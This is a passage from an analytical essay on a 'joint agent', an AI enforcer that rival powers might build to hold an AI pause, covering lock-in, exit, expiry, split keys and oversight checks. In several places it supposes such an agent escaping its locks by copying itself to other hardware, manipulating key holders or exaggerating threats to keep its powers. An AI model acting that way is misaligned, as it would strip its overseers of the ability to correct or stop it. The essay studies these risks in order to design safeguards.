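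Forethought's argument about lock-in assumes AI that can do everything a human can, at least as well and as cheaply. It makes three claims about what people could then do:

- They could preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
- They could build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves implied that they should stop.
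- If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

A joint agent built by the leading powers is an institution of this kind. Forethought also makes this connection, suggesting that groups with different values might solve commitment problems by designing AI systems around a compromise and giving them the military means to enforce it. The qualities that would make a joint agent a good commitment device could also lock in the bargain.

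These claims are about feasibility, and Forethought does not say that anyone will build such an institution. Its argument also depends on demanding conditions. The institution must begin with uncontested military and economic dominance, be able to produce any number of AIs that stay loyal to its goals, and try to keep its power. Somebody must also have solved the alignment problem well enough to give AIs those goals.

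Forethought expects a trustworthy AI to be easier to build for a dominant institution than for today's developers. Human-level AI would be enough, and the institution could take its time, because it could ban any rival system that was more capable but less reliable. A joint agent would have the same advantage after the handover, but the parties would first have to build a trustworthy agent while still competing, and the methods for checking whether an agent is trustworthy are not yet good enough.

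Forethought is fairly confident that an institution could store its values safely and fend off attackers. It is less sure that the institution could stop its AIs' goals from shifting as they learned about the world. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, it thinks a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and puts the chance that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more. It is especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could avoid most sources of change.

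Several measures could limit drift. The institution could often reset its AIs to a well-tested state and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that had learned the most. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and follow the majority. If each of nine copies had an independent 5 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that most of them had drifted would be about one in 30,000. However, if all nine had inherited the same mistake from the original, the vote would not correct it.

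The institution could also keep its AIs away from arguments that might change their goals, and in the extreme case it could halt progress in philosophy. That would defeat the purpose of a pause meant to give the parties time to work out what matters. Forethought thinks the AIs are unlikely to be so fragile that the institution would have to control which ideas spread. The parties could test for this fragility before the handover by showing copies of the agent the best arguments against its mandate.

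Past regimes that hoped to last forever are a poor guide to how long the joint agent would survive. Forethought attributes their instability to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and new technologies that favoured other values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. A joint agent with power over the whole world would have no foreign enemies and would not have to die, and its job might include slowing technological change.

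It might also be unclear when a temporary arrangement starts to become permanent. An institution can pay for a few decades of stability at first and add more later. Once the parties have paid for central enforcement and for vetting every important AI system, they might be able to make the arrangement last a hundred times longer for little extra money. If they repeatedly extended a pause for good reasons, it could turn into lock-in without anyone having chosen it.

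A stable agent can still leave the future open. The institutions Forethought describes stop when their own values imply that they should, so an agent with the same stability could be given a mandate to protect a period of deliberation that then expires, if the expiry rules worked. Having no guardian also carries a risk. According to Forethought, some stability may be necessary to prevent somebody else from locking in bad values.

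### What the parties' consent is worth

Unlike a conqueror, a joint agent has the agreement of the rivals who build it. Each party expects to do better than under the fallback, which should rule out the most one-sided designs. No party owns the agent, so none can legally redirect it to private ends. These are advantages over a race in which the winner sets all the terms.

Consent means less when a party gives it under threat. In the earlier example of Nash's bargaining rule, A's promise to use a new weapon lowered B's expected score from 6 to 5.25, and B still had reason to sign. B's signature would show only that it preferred the agent to an attack.

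International law makes a similar distinction. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the principles of the UN Charter. But no court could annul a joint agent after the handover unless the agent cooperated.

If the danger comes from the race itself and not from one side threatening the other, both sides are under pressure and their consent carries more weight. Agreeing early can also improve that consent. *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of Bostrom's discussion of collaboration, explains that partners benefit from starting before they know who will gain most. A government that doesn't know whether it will lead or lag needs terms it could accept in either position. But early on, few people recognise the project as important.

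The parties may also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, both governments willingly install an agent that serves the AIs that designed it.

Even informed and willing consent has limits. A few officials sign for hundreds of millions of citizens, and those officials leave office. In a democracy, voters who regret their choice can usually choose again within a few years. If the agent makes withdrawal impossible, a single government's decision has to justify everything the agent does afterwards, and even a freely made decision seems insufficient for that.

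### A narrow mandate with unlimited means

The mandate might still be so narrow that people hardly noticed the agent. Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that acts as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security, and is almost undetectable in everyday life. He warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or tend to micromanage and expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often do.

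He is right that a machine need not want more power. But a mandate restrains the agent only while the agent follows it. An agent ordered to deal only with launch sites, but strong enough to defeat any army, is also strong enough to take over everything else.

A perfectly faithful agent might also need to widen its activities, because rare events are hard to prevent completely. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could each make an irreversible move, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of attempting one in any year. Over 30 years, the agent would face about 30 attempts. If it stopped 99 per cent of attempts, there would still be a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the agent would have to stop about 99.97 per cent of attempts.

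An agent with no ambitions of its own would have good grounds to ask for more inspectors, then for cameras, and then for limits on what laboratories may publish. Each request might be reasonable, and the parties would find it hard to refuse, since they built the agent to prevent the failures these measures guard against. They could limit such expansion by accepting some risk in advance. A mandate that required the agent to use only agreed methods would leave a larger chance of failure, but it would keep the surveillance within limits.

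The parties might also keep most of the agent's powers switched off. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarises a paper that includes "conditional stabilization" among the aims of AI policy, meaning the ability to establish a singleton, or intensive global surveillance, if needed. A joint agent could work this way, with sensors in place but inactive until the parties voted to turn them on. This would protect people's privacy in ordinary times, provided the agent could not turn the sensors on by itself.

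The parties could also limit its weapons. For instance, an agent that could shut down data centres but had no missiles would be much less dangerous. But any party that kept its missiles could defy it. An agent strong enough to restrain all the parties would therefore also be strong enough to misuse its power.

### Mistakes with no rival left to correct them

Bostrom says a major risk of creating a singleton is that it will turn out bad, and all of civilisation will go wrong with it. In a world of many states, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Some of its people may emigrate, technology from abroad may help it recover, and the success of other countries gives reformers an example. Forethought cites an argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

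Without these pressures, mistakes could last much longer. If rival states had a 2 per cent chance each year of correcting a serious error, the error would last about 50 years on average. If a joint agent reduced that chance to 0.002 per cent, the error would last about 50,000 years.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger. A joint agent would start with some variety, because the parties would remain separate states with their own laws and economies. One state could show by example that its schools or taxes worked better, but not that the mandate was wrong, because the mandate would apply to all of them.

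The joint agent can also be compared with an unrestrained race, not just with the present world. If one party won the race outright, it too would have no rival left to correct it, and it would have chosen its values alone. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 60 per cent chance of producing such a winner, and a winner has a 20 per cent chance of imposing something terrible. The race then carries a 12 per cent risk of a permanent disaster of this kind. A joint agent would be safer on this measure only if its risk of permanent disaster was below 12 per cent.

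The figures are invented, but the objection that a joint agent has no rivals also applies to the winner of a race. The objection is much stronger if a treaty or bound agents could preserve several powers. Rivals with a reasonable chance of holding the pause with a weaker device would, by building a joint agent, give up a working system of correction for more certainty.

### People outside the bargain

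If the United States and China built a joint agent by themselves, it would have to restrain everyone else too, since a pause that bound only two countries would leave a third free to launch its own probes. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, so most of the people under the agent's power would have had no part in creating it.

Kokotajlo has used the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for a takeover by AI. The colonial period also includes a precedent for strong rivals making deals at the expense of others. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. The treaty lowered the risk of war between them, but they did not consult the people who already lived in those lands.

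Alliances with stronger powers have given only limited protection. Local allies helped Cortés overthrow the Aztec empire and then came under Spanish rule. A smaller country that supplied chips or inspectors for a joint agent should therefore ask for rights in the agent's mandate instead of relying on gratitude.

The comparison has limits, because Spain and Portugal did not hand their fleets to an enforcer that could stop them both. A joint agent that prevented the great powers from seizing territory might protect small countries better than anything does today. Whether it did would depend on the text of the agreement, because an agent that upheld only the two powers' promises to each other would have no duty to intervene when one of them harmed a third party.

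Merged values could be worse for outsiders. A group with no weight in the objective counts only as much as the parties care about it. Suppose one plan scores 7 for A, 7 for B and −50 for the rest of the world, while another scores 6 for everybody. If A's and B's scores already include any concern they have for others, the agent will choose the first plan, whatever weights A and B have agreed on.

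Bostrom's "common good principle", as *Superintelligence 28* reports it, would rule this out. It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Rivals could apply it by reserving part of space for non-members, giving other states a way to bring complaints, or letting them join later under the original terms. Each concession would leave the rivals with less, so they are more likely to agree to it before they know how much they would be giving up.

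Future people have no government to bargain for them. About 130 million babies are born each year, so roughly four billion people would be born during a 30-year pause, and none of them could have agreed to it. A pause would still benefit them by leaving them more of the long-term future to decide, whereas an agent that served its founders' merged values forever would leave them almost none of it.

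### If AIs no longer need the law

People could also be left out of the bargain because AIs negotiated it without them. The economist Robin Hanson hoped that law would protect people in that case. He compared their position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in, who has few skills to offer and so mainly needs the locals to respect property rights. If robots used the same laws with people that they used to keep the peace among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

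The savings could be very large. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that humans' total income would grow enormously even if nobody earned a wage, as long as humans could keep ownership of the capital.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai doubted that people could rely on the law for protection. He argued that AIs that can merge their utility functions have no conflicts left for a court to settle, so they have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect people. To the extent that AIs will be able to merge, he thought that trying to preserve today's legal institutions into the AI era is likely to be futile.

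His argument applies more strongly to merged values than to a joint enforcer. Merging removes the need for rules between the parties, whereas an enforcer exists to uphold written rules. With an enforcer, some law therefore survives, and it protects people if it names them. Humans would be unwise to depend on clauses that AIs had written for their own disputes, because the AIs could drop those clauses once they had settled the disputes. Separate protections that only humans could waive would be safer.

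A contributor to another forum discussion objected that AIs' ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will probably improve gradually. People would see AI power concentrating and could pull back before the harm became extreme. They would also probably hand over control when AIs were only modestly better than humans at coordinating, long before any AIs could act as a single, perfectly coordinated coalition.

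The contributor thinks law has a stronger basis than Dai allows. Agents with different values and different amounts of power tend to develop laws, trade and compromise, because even powerful agents usually lose less this way than through war. On this view, a few agents that coordinate unusually well would not necessarily bring down the whole system. Another participant replied that even if progress is gradual, sufficiently advanced AIs could still eventually act as one agent.

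The objection is persuasive for an economy with many AIs of varying ability, which would probably need contracts for a long time. It is less persuasive for a joint agent, because the parties concentrate power deliberately and on a schedule. Their ability to coordinate may improve slowly for years, and then they sign an agreement and replace the chips within a year. People could still watch for early signs, such as AIs from competing firms no longer using contracts with each other. That might mean the AIs had found a substitute that gave humans no protection.

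### Agents that their owners can shut down

Dai also argued that a corrigible AI, meaning one willing to let people shut it down or change how it functions, "seemingly" could not merge with an AI that was not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. Corrigibility means little unless the AI also makes sure that people can do the same to any successor it helps to build.

Suppose A's AI accepts shutdown by A's government, and B's AI doesn't accept shutdown by anyone. If the merged agent obeys a shutdown order from A's government, A's officials can stop it from pursuing the goals of B's AI. If it refuses the order, A's AI has helped create a successor that A's government cannot stop, which a corrigible AI is not supposed to do. Either way, one of the two AIs has a reason to reject the merger.

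The problem remains when each AI obeys its own government. If either government alone can shut the merged agent down, it can remove the enforcer just before breaking the pause. If both must agree to shut it down, neither keeps the control it had over its own AI. Each government would have to release its AI from part of its duty to obey before the merger could go ahead.

If both governments created one council and both AIs accepted its authority, the AIs would be corrigible "in the same way," as Dai puts it, and could merge without either escaping control. But the governments would have to trust the council before they had the joint agent, which was meant to make up for their lack of trust. They could start with a council whose only power was to stop the agent, since they might agree on that more easily than on how to govern together.

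Dai worried mainly about competition. He expected the ability to coordinate to be an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so a safety method that prevents merging could put an AI at a disadvantage. If several non-corrigible AIs had already merged, a government that kept its own AI under control might face a stronger coalition that it could not join. It would be tempted to give up the off-switch to join.

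This suggests that the easiest joint agents to create may be the hardest to correct. Governments that still control their AIs can avoid this by refusing to let them merge on such terms. Refusing would be easier if the governments had agreed early on that only AIs with an acceptable shutdown arrangement could take part in building the agent.

### A checklist for a proposed design

A reviewer should judge a design by what the agent will probably do as well as what it can do. Forethought avoids defining lock-in by whether anyone can make a change, partly because some AIs may be built to dislike certain changes. A joint agent might be able to rewrite its mandate but certain never to do so.

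The parties, and anyone else who would live under the agent, should answer the questions below before the handover, while the answers can still change the design.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who could defeat the agent? | The parties together, until it has passed a long trial | Nobody, from its first day in full operation |
| What may it watch? | A short list, such as chips and launch sites | Anything it considers relevant |
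| Which new rivals may it stop? | Those preparing a forbidden move | Any that might become stronger than it |
| Why did each party agree? | It preferred the terms to a tolerable fallback | A rival threatened to attack it |
| What can outsiders do? | Complain, join, and claim a reserved share | Obey |
| Who can correct or stop it? | People whom all parties accept, and tests show that it complies | Nobody, or one party alone |
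| May people argue against the mandate? | Yes, and the agent helps them to be heard | Only if the arguments do not affect its goals |
| What happens when deliberation ends? | The agent gives up its special powers | It carries on, or decides the outcome itself |
| What do independent forecasters expect? | About as many possible futures as before | Far fewer |

Any agent that can enforce a pause against great powers will raise some worries, especially about who could defeat it. The most serious case is an agent that nobody can defeat or correct and that has no reason to give up its powers. Such an agent would lock in the future even if every party had consented to it and its mandate were only a page long.

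Merged values would probably do worse on this test than a joint enforcer. An agent that pursues its makers' combined goals has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change those goals, and its task has no natural end. An enforcer can have a list of forbidden moves and a set end to its work. An agent that only counted chips and reported the results would do best because it would have no force to misuse, but the parties would have to stop any cheating themselves.

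## Exit, expiry and revision

Rivals who build a joint agent will want some way to leave it or change it, in case it goes wrong or they change their minds. But if a party can leave easily, the agent doesn't commit anyone, because that party can stay until it is ready to make an irreversible move and then leave. If nobody can leave, everyone could be locked into the founders' terms for as long as the agent lasts.

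A hypothetical example shows how sharply these aims conflict. Suppose each of two parties has an independent 5 per cent chance every year of wanting to leave. If either may leave, the arrangement has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any one year (0.95 × 0.95) and about a 13 per cent chance of surviving 20. If it ends only when both want to leave in the same year, its chance of surviving 20 years is about 95 per cent. But there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one party will want to leave during those 20 years, and under this rule that party would almost always have to stay.

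Whether that is good depends on why the party wants to leave. If A has found a way to win, B has good reason to keep A in. If the agent has a serious flaw, both should want to stop it. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes both want out, and each party also has a 4 per cent chance of wanting out for reasons of its own. If both must agree to end the arrangement, it has a 79 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, and about six in seven of the endings come from a shared flaw. A joint rule therefore lets the parties end the arrangement over a shared flaw, but usually stops one from leaving for its own reasons. It fails when the flaw hurts only one side, for example if the agent keeps reading an ambiguous clause in A's favour.

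There are also rules between these extremes, and the original 5 per cent figure gives a rough idea of how they compare.

| Rule for ending the arrangement | What happens to a party that alone wants out | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Either may leave at any time | It leaves at once | 13 per cent |
| Either may leave after a notice period, during which half of all wishes to leave fade | It leaves if it still wants to | 36 per cent |
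| Ten-year terms, which both must renew | It waits for up to ten years | 81 per cent |
| Both must want out in the same year | It stays | 95 per cent |

The figure for ten-year terms assumes that a party is no more likely to want to leave in a renewal year than in any other year, which is probably wrong.

### Leaving with notice

States have long written exits into treaties. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, sorts withdrawal clauses into five types. Depending on the type, a state may leave at any time, only after a fixed number of years, only at set intervals, or only on a particular occasion, or it leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement.

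Treaty clauses that let a state leave on its own usually require six or 12 months' notice. The state remains bound during that time and stays responsible for earlier breaches. The notice period gives the other parties warning and the departing state time to reconsider.

The notice period for a joint agent would have to be at least as long as the other parties need to protect themselves. If B has closed its chip factories and would take three years to reopen them, 12 months' notice leaves it exposed for two years. The leaver can also prepare before it gives notice, so the other parties depend on earlier inspections to detect those preparations. On the day the notice ran out, treaty-following agents would stop refusing orders that the treaty had forbidden.

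A party can also use the threat of leaving to get better terms. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, put pressure on their members to change course, and later rejoined. The parties to a joint agent could discourage this by suspending a leaver's vote on amendments during the notice period, though that would also punish a party with a genuine complaint.

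Arms-control treaties often let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state has to give its reasons, but it generally decides for itself whether the events qualify. The Geneva Conventions are stricter in one respect, because a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains bound until peace. A joint agent's mandate could similarly bar departures during a crisis, but then a party could stop its rival from leaving by provoking one.

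Easy exits do not always lead to many departures. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral agreements that the UN registered between 1945 and 2004, and they involved only 191 of the agreements. This may be because leaving has lasting consequences. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawal harms a state's relations with the treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. That would deter a state that expects to need partners for the next 30 years, but not one that is about to take permanent control.

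The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has no end date, and a state may leave with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, the state must hand over or disable every chip cluster above the permitted size, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. If the remaining parties find credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence, they may still act against it, by force if necessary.

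A state could therefore leave the institution without regaining the means to break the ban. This may be the most useful form of exit for a shared pause, since it removes the main reason to leave dishonestly, but it also makes an honest departure unattractive. If a joint agent enforced these terms, a state that left would still be subject to the agent's power and would have given up its vote on how the agent used it.

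### Why an expiry date starts a race

Under an expiry clause, the agent loses its powers on a fixed date unless the parties renew them. The parties can therefore change their minds without overpowering the agent or agreeing on what is wrong with it. Anyone who wants the agent to continue has to persuade the others.

An expiry date also brings back the original problem. Suppose the agent will shut down at the end of year 20, and a party needs three years to prepare to seize the resources of space. Both might start in year 17. But a party that starts in year 16 will be further ahead on the last day, so its rival has reason to start in year 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A party that expects a race anyway also has less to lose by breaking the pause early. Only the agent's ability to detect and forbid preparations restrains the parties, and it may be hard to tell a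 rocket factory built for the day after expiry from one that serves ordinary trade.

Renewal gives the parties another chance to bargain hard. The side that fears the race less can demand a larger share of space in return for signing. If the agent wanted to keep its powers, it might also interfere by exaggerating a threat in the months before the vote.

The parties could soften the race by voting early. If they decided in year 15 whether to renew in year 20, the agent would still have five years of full power to police the preparations of any party that voted no.

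Another option is to make the agent's shutdown date unpredictable. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a party's secret preparations. If the party knows the date, it needs to hide them for perhaps a year and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. If the agent instead has a 5 per cent chance of shutting down each year, the average wait is 20 years, and the chance of hiding preparations for that long is about 12 per cent. The parties could decide whether the agent shuts down by drawing a random number each year, using the same method they use to choose a training seed that neither can steer. But the arrangement would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, and it might end during a crisis.

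Some obligations could also outlast the agent's other powers. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends, according to Helfer. Inspections of chip factories and launch sites could continue for as long, though the parties would then have to respond to any violations themselves.

Fixed terms worked differently in two arms treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a 25-year term, which served as a trial period before its parties extended the treaty indefinitely in a single decision in 1995. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of at most five years, so after 15 years the two countries would have to negotiate a replacement or do without one.

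### Returning power in agreed shares

The parties can reduce what a party gains by being ready on the last day if they agree at the start how the agent will return their chips and weapons. A party that had secretly built up its industry would still receive only its agreed share.

Returning power reverses the handover and passes through the same dangerous period. Suppose A joined with twice B's strength, and the agent gives power back in the same two-to-one proportion. Under the earlier model of defection, the agent and B together can restrain A only while the agent holds more than a quarter of each side's strength. Once the agent has returned three quarters, A can break out, even though the agent still holds the remaining quarter. Splitting the returned power evenly would prevent this, but A would leave weaker than it arrived and might refuse to join on those terms.

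The agent could also keep the last portion until both sides had behaved well for several years. The parties would then argue about what counted as good behaviour and what their shares were worth. After 20 years, the chips they handed over would be scrap, and a party could gain a lot by taking its share as new factories while its rival received old ones.

### The Coal and Steel Community

The European Coal and Steel Community is a useful precedent because its members pooled control of industries they needed for war and set a date for the arrangement to end. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed its treaty in April 1951. The European Commission's *Founding treaty of EU’s predecessor turns 75* (2026) describes the treaty as the first that led to the creation of the European Union.

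A new body called the High Authority could intervene in the member countries' coal and steel markets. Its members swore to serve the general interest and did not represent their countries, according to CVCE's *The signing of the ECSC Treaty*.

The treaty's final provisions, in the text published by CVCE (1997), set a term of 50 years and included no right to withdraw. Ordinary amendments needed ratification by every member. A quicker route was available if experience, or "a profound change in the economic or technical conditions", made it necessary to adapt the High Authority's powers. The High Authority and five sixths of the Council of Ministers, which represented the governments, could together propose a change. The change could not alter the Community's aims or the balance between its institutions. It took effect if the Community's court found that it met these limits and the Community's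 assembly approved it by three quarters of the votes.

Rivals could make the technical details of a joint agent's mandate easier to change than its purpose, since the details will go out of date much sooner. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty, a majority of the council can change technical definitions, but a change to the treaty's purposes or voting rules fails if any party objects. A majority could still keep redefining "AI chip" until the ban covered almost nothing, so the parties would need a court with the power to reject such changes.

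Governments could block the High Authority's use of emergency powers. During a coal crisis in 1959, it wanted to limit how much each firm produced, but it needed the Council's approval. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* describes how the governments disagreed about the remedy and the Council refused on 14 May. A report of the vote reproduced by CVCE (1997) lists Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as voting in favour. A joint agent that needed the same approval would be easier for governments to accept, but it could do nothing about a great power's rocket programme while its council was divided over whether there was an emergency.

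The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) expired on schedule on 23 July 2002, and nobody raced to prepare for it. Pappalardo explains in *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* that its members had decided in the early 1990s to move its activities gradually to the wider European Community. The European Community took over all the ECSC's assets and debts the day after the expiry. The income from the assets went to research, with 72.8 per cent going to steel research, according to Helen Bower.

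However, the members of the European Coal and Steel Community had nothing to race for when its treaty expired in 2002. They were close partners by then, coal and steel no longer decided wars, and the Community's powers passed to a larger union instead of returning to separate states. The High Authority had also been far weaker than a joint agent would be. It had no army, did not own the mines or steelworks, and relied on national authorities to collect its fines. If a government defied it, it could withhold payments or let other members take trade measures, but only with the consent of two thirds of the Council.

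The history of the European Coal and Steel Community offers little evidence about whether rivals could safely take back their weapons from a machine. It does suggest that an expiry date is much less dangerous when the parties have spent the agreement's term building something they all prefer to the old rivalry. Ten years of preparation was enough for coal and steel, but the parties to a joint agent should probably start preparing earlier than that.

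### Amendment and split keys

If the parties can amend the mandate whenever they all agree, they can fix any mistake that they all recognise. But they cannot fix a mistake that benefits one side unless that side consents, and each party can demand a favour in return for its consent. The rule also leaves outsiders exposed, because two founders who had promised smaller countries a share of space could later agree to delete the promise. The smaller countries would need a vote on any clause that protected them.

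Split keys are a technical way to enforce such rules. The agent accepts an instruction only if it carries digital signatures from enough key-holders. If the two parties held one key each, the agent could require both signatures. Adding a neutral third key-holder would let it require any two of the three, so neither party could block a needed correction by itself. Under this rule, if each holder had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of wanting to end the arrangement, it would have an 86 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. But whoever won over the neutral holder could outvote the other side, so both parties would put great effort into choosing that holder, and later into bribing or frightening it.

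The parties could make the agent easier to stop than to strengthen by requiring different numbers of signatures for different actions. For instance, one signature might be enough to halt the agent for a month, while any increase in its powers might require signatures from every party.

A party that wanted to break the pause could first use its signature to halt the agent, so the parties have to decide what happens to the chips while the agent is halted. If the chips can run only the agent, they sit idle, and no party gets its old AI back. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft suggest a related mechanism, in which new chips work only while several parties keep approving their licences.

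A general shutdown helps whoever has the most hidden chips, though. If A has hidden 5 per cent of the world's computing power and B has hidden 1 per cent, the difference hardly matters while the agent is running. Once all the other chips are shut down, A has five times as much computing power as B. A shutdown would also cut off any hospitals and power grids that relied on the chips, so the parties might be afraid to use their keys when they should.

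All these locks work only if the agent cannot get around them. An agent that had copied itself to other hardware could ignore the keys, and a persuasive one might convince the key holders to do what it wants.

### Coups, elections and takeovers

A party's key may end up with someone other than the government that signed the agreement. During the Coal and Steel Community's 50 years, France adopted a new constitution after an army revolt in Algeria, and West Germany absorbed East Germany. If two parties each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a coup or a collapse, the chance of at least one such event in 50 years is 63 per cent.

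Suppose a general seizes A's capital and claims A's key. If the agent accepts whoever controls the capital, the key becomes another reason to attempt a coup. If it accepts only a lawful successor, it has to judge which governments are legitimate, which gives it a great deal of political power. It could instead freeze the key until the dispute is over, but then A's people couldn't use the key to protect themselves against a faulty agent, and B might finance a coup just to have A's key frozen.

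International law generally treats a new government as bound by its predecessor's treaties. Helfer describes how North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the rights in the covenant belong to the people living in a country, and that a change of government cannot take them away. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee. A key could likewise belong to A's people, with the government holding it on their behalf.

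The parties could divide each country's key between, say, its legislature, highest court and head of government, and require two of them to sign. That would help against a rogue president, but less against an army that had arrested all three. A country could also require two votes, with an election in between, before it used its key to leave, though a military government could fake both votes. The delay would frustrate voters who had just elected a government to get them out, but they would still have a lawful way to leave within a few years.

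The problem takes a different form when a company or an AI holds a key. A rival can buy the company, and the AI's developer can retrain the AI. The agreement should specify whether a retrained AI is still the same party.

### Agents with less power to misuse

The parties will have less need to escape from an agent with limited powers. One option is an agent that can forbid but not act. It might have the power to lock chips and refuse launch permits, but no soldiers, factories or missiles. Its mistakes would then mostly be blocking things it should have allowed, which people can often put right later. But somebody else would have to deal with a secret launch site that could launch without a permit.

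An agent that can forbid anything can steer events by forbidding every choice except one. Its mandate should therefore bar it from blocking amendments, and its prohibitions could lapse unless people renew them. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the head of the enforcement agency can tighten certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days without the council's approval. A party could exploit such a rule by delaying the council until a ban expired.

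The parties could also build several agents to check one another. Suppose there are three, any two can overrule the third, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of going badly wrong. The chance that at least two go wrong is then about 0.12 per cent. But if all three share the same data and training code, the risk could be close to 2 per cent. Using separate teams and hardware would help, but the parties would have to verify three agents instead of one. The agents might also deadlock or fight one another.

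If Dai is right about how readily AIs would merge, three agents that are supposed to restrain one another may also have reason to act as one. The parties would have to forbid that explicitly and keep checking for signs of it.

### Pooled computing that its members can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines several of these designs. States would place most of the computing power used for advanced AI in a few monitored sites, under an international body modelled on the High Authority. This body would develop AI for its members. If a state committed a violation, the body could cut off its access, first to the best models and eventually to general computing.

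The members would keep two checks on the body. A large enough minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote for a pause in AI progress or switch off computing sites remotely. Member states with powerful enough weapons could also bomb the sites, even if somebody had captured the body and disabled the voting system. The plan would place the sites in remote areas to limit casualties.

The 30 per cent threshold is meant to prevent a majority from shielding a dangerous project and a single state from abusing the switch. With ten members, three would have to agree to a shutdown. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of wanting one, the chance of at least one shutdown in 20 years would be 21 per cent. If six had to agree, that chance would be below one in 10,000.

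Real members would not act independently. A great power with two loyal allies could trigger the switch whenever it liked, and it would have a reason to sponsor more allies as members. With only two members, each would make up more than 30 per cent of the membership, so either rival could trigger the switch alone.

The proposal leaves military force with the states so that they can correct the central body, but this weakens the pause. A state that can bomb the body's sites if they are captured can also bomb them when it breaks the pause, even if they have not been captured. According to the proposal, members should have no rational reason to defect, because the central body would have far more computing power than any defector. That holds only if the body's computers survive the first attack, and the plan deliberately makes them easy to destroy. The system would therefore deter gradual cheating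 better than a sudden strike.

How states reach the agreement is also a concern. The author wants states such as France and Britain to announce in advance that they might act against advanced AI built outside the pool, beginning with mild measures and possibly ending with missile strikes. This might get reluctant states to negotiate, but they would then be consenting under threat. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

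Under the plan, states would regain control of more computing power as the situation became more stable, and the central body would move towards a monitoring role. The plan sets no fixed date for this. The body's leaders would serve fixed terms, but unless the members decided when the situation was stable enough, the leaders would be judging whether they were still needed.
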